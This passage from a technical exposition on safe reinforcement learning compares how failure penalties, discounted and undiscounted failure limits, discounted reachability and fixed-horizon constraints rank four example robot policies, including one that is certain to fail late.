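With a penalty p on failure, the designer maximises the return minus pF. C is best for p up to about 886, B for p between about 886 and about 1,930, and D for larger p, while A is never best.

Only a penalty in the middle range selects the same policy as an undiscounted limit of 0.05 on failure probability, and that range depends on the scale of the rewards. A penalty of 1,000 selects B, but the same penalty selects C if the designer doubles every reward and D if the designer halves every reward. Neither change affects the limit.

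Much of the difficulty comes from discounting the penalty. With an undiscounted penalty, as in the method of Cordiano and colleagues, B is best for any penalty between about 26 and 1,911. The lower threshold drops so far because C's collapse now incurs the full penalty instead of 4.9% of it. The upper threshold hardly moves because B fails at step 1, when discounting barely reduces the penalty.

An algorithm that adjusts the undiscounted penalty to meet the 0.05 limit would settle at about 26.4, where B and C are equally good. It could keep alternating between the two policies, as on the ledge, but here one has a 2% lifetime risk of failure and the other is certain to fail.

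Finding a suitable penalty is also hard in practice. In a drone task, Mestres and colleagues penalized an ordinary learning algorithm for collisions and for coming too close to obstacles. It still traded safety for reward, and larger penalties made training unstable. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

### Changing the discount factor

Suppose the designer keeps the reward discount at 0.99, so that the returns stay the same, and changes only the discount in F.

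| Safety discount | F for A | F for B | F for C | Policies with F ≤ 0.05 | Best of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | A, B, C, D | C |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.049 | B, C, D | C |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.74 | B, D | B |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.020 | 0.97 | B, D | B |

At γ = 0.999, C no longer qualifies, and the discounted limit selects the same policy as the undiscounted one. C qualifies at γ = 0.99 but not at 0.9901, a difference that a designer would hardly expect to matter.

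At γ = 0.9, a stricter limit would not help. B has the largest F of the four policies, so any limit that allows B also allows the two that are certain to fail. B has a lower F than both A and C only when γ is above about 0.987.

Raising γ to 0.999 works here because the shelf collapses at step 300. If it lasted until step 2,995, C would have an F just under 0.05 at γ = 0.999 and a return of 120, and the designer would again choose a policy that is certain to fail.

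If the designer also raises the reward discount to 0.999, the returns become 500.3 for A, 882.0 for B, 311.1 for C and 500 for D. B is now best even without a constraint, because a robot that fails at step 300 loses most of its discounted reward. Anyone who tests a discounted safety constraint by changing a single shared γ may therefore credit the constraint with an improvement that came from the objective. The penalty needed to obtain D also rises from about 1,930 to 19,100, because B's extra return is about ten times as large while its F hardly changes.

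On some tasks, γ makes little difference. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* reports that in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, setting γ to 0.98 or 0.995 did not significantly change the return or the number of failures. This is probably because a pole that can no longer be saved falls soon afterwards. A problem like C's cannot show up on such a benchmark.

### Discounted reachability

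Under the discounted safety Bellman equation, with margins of 1 before failure and −1 after it, the safety values at γ = 0.99 are 0.82 for A, 0.96 for B, 0.90 for C and 1 for D. All are positive, so a designer who treats positive values as safe would choose C.

At a safety discount of 0.999, C's value falls to −0.48, which excludes it, but A's is still positive at 0.0005. Of the remaining policies, A has the highest return at a reward discount of 0.99, so the designer would replace one policy that is certain to fail with another that is also certain to fail. A's value turns negative once γ exceeds 1/1.001, or about 0.999001. B's value stays near 0.96 however close γ gets to 1, so the sign test of Rao and colleagues would still count B as safe.

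λ-Reachability, the method of Chen and colleagues, misses C's collapse when λ and δ are both 0.99 but detects it when λ is 0.999.

With the discounted signed margin, only D qualifies, whatever the value of γ, but at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.05 is enough to make C look safe.

### A limit of 200 steps

Suppose the designer limits the chance of failing within 200 steps to 5%. That chance is 18% for A, 2% for B and zero for C and D, so the best permitted policy is again C. Even a limit of zero would allow C, because the shelf is still standing at step 200. Under the 5% limit, extending the period to 300 steps excludes C and makes B the best permitted policy.

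Enforcing the 200-step limit through F can change the choice. The threshold on F that guarantees the limit is 0.05 × γ^200. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.0067, and only D meets it, although B and C both meet the original requirement. At γ = 0.999 the threshold is 0.041, and B meets it too.

The constraint of Mestres and colleagues does not count failures after step 200. If the robot incurs a cost only once, when it fails, their threshold is 0.0216 for γ = 0.99. The discounted costs are 0.080 for A, 0.0198 for B and zero for C, so C is best, as under the direct limit. However, the guarantee is much looser, because the constraint ensures only that the chance of failing within 200 steps is at most 16%. With γ = 1 this bound would be exactly 5%, but a γ below 1, together with their smoothed cost, performed better in their experiments.

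### The formulations side by side

| Formulation | What it requires | Late failure | Does the update contract? | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted failure limit or cost budget | Expected discounted failures or costs stay within a limit | Counts less the later it comes | Yes, for a fixed policy or multiplier | How late failures can come, to choose γ and the limit |
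| Failure penalty | Nothing directly; failure lowers the return | Costs less the later it comes | Yes | Scale of rewards, delay before failure, rarest dangerous transition |
| Fixed-horizon limit | Chance of failing within H steps is at most δ | Counts fully up to H, then not at all | Not needed; the calculation ends after H rounds | How long the robot will operate |
| Undiscounted limit | Chance of ever failing is at most δ | Counts fully | No, in general | Transition probabilities, or bounds that make learning possible |
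| Almost-sure safety | Chance of ever failing is zero | Counts fully | Yes, if computed as F = 0 | Which transitions are possible |
| Worst-case reachability | No modelled disturbance can cause failure | Counts fully | No | A margin and the possible disturbances |
| Discounted safety Bellman equation | The discounted safety value is positive | Earlier positive margins can outweigh it | Yes | How late failures can come, to choose γ and the margins together |

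Wachi and colleagues call one constraint a conservative approximation of another if every policy that meets the first also meets the second. Almost-sure safety is a conservative approximation of the undiscounted limit. The undiscounted limit is in turn a conservative approximation of the discounted limit with the same δ, because F never exceeds the chance of ever failing. In the example, only D meets almost-sure safety, B and D meet the undiscounted limit, and B, C and D meet the discounted limit. The best return rises from 50 to 88.2 to 114.1.

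Wachi and colleagues also observe that stricter, almost-sure constraints usually reduce reward, and they advise choosing a formulation according to the level of safety the application needs. Convenience can lead to a different choice, because they found in their 2024 survey that the algorithms in widely used software packages mostly handle limits on discounted cost, either in expectation or with probability one.

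The amount of data needed to tell the four policies apart varies greatly. One run of 300 steps is enough to see C fail, but a designer who stops every run at step 200 will never see it. If runs instead end at the geometric horizon with γ = 0.99, only 4.9% reach the collapse, and it takes 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing A fail with the same probability takes 2,995 steps. Seeing B fail takes 149 fresh starts, because a run of B that gets past step 1 never fails, however long it continues.
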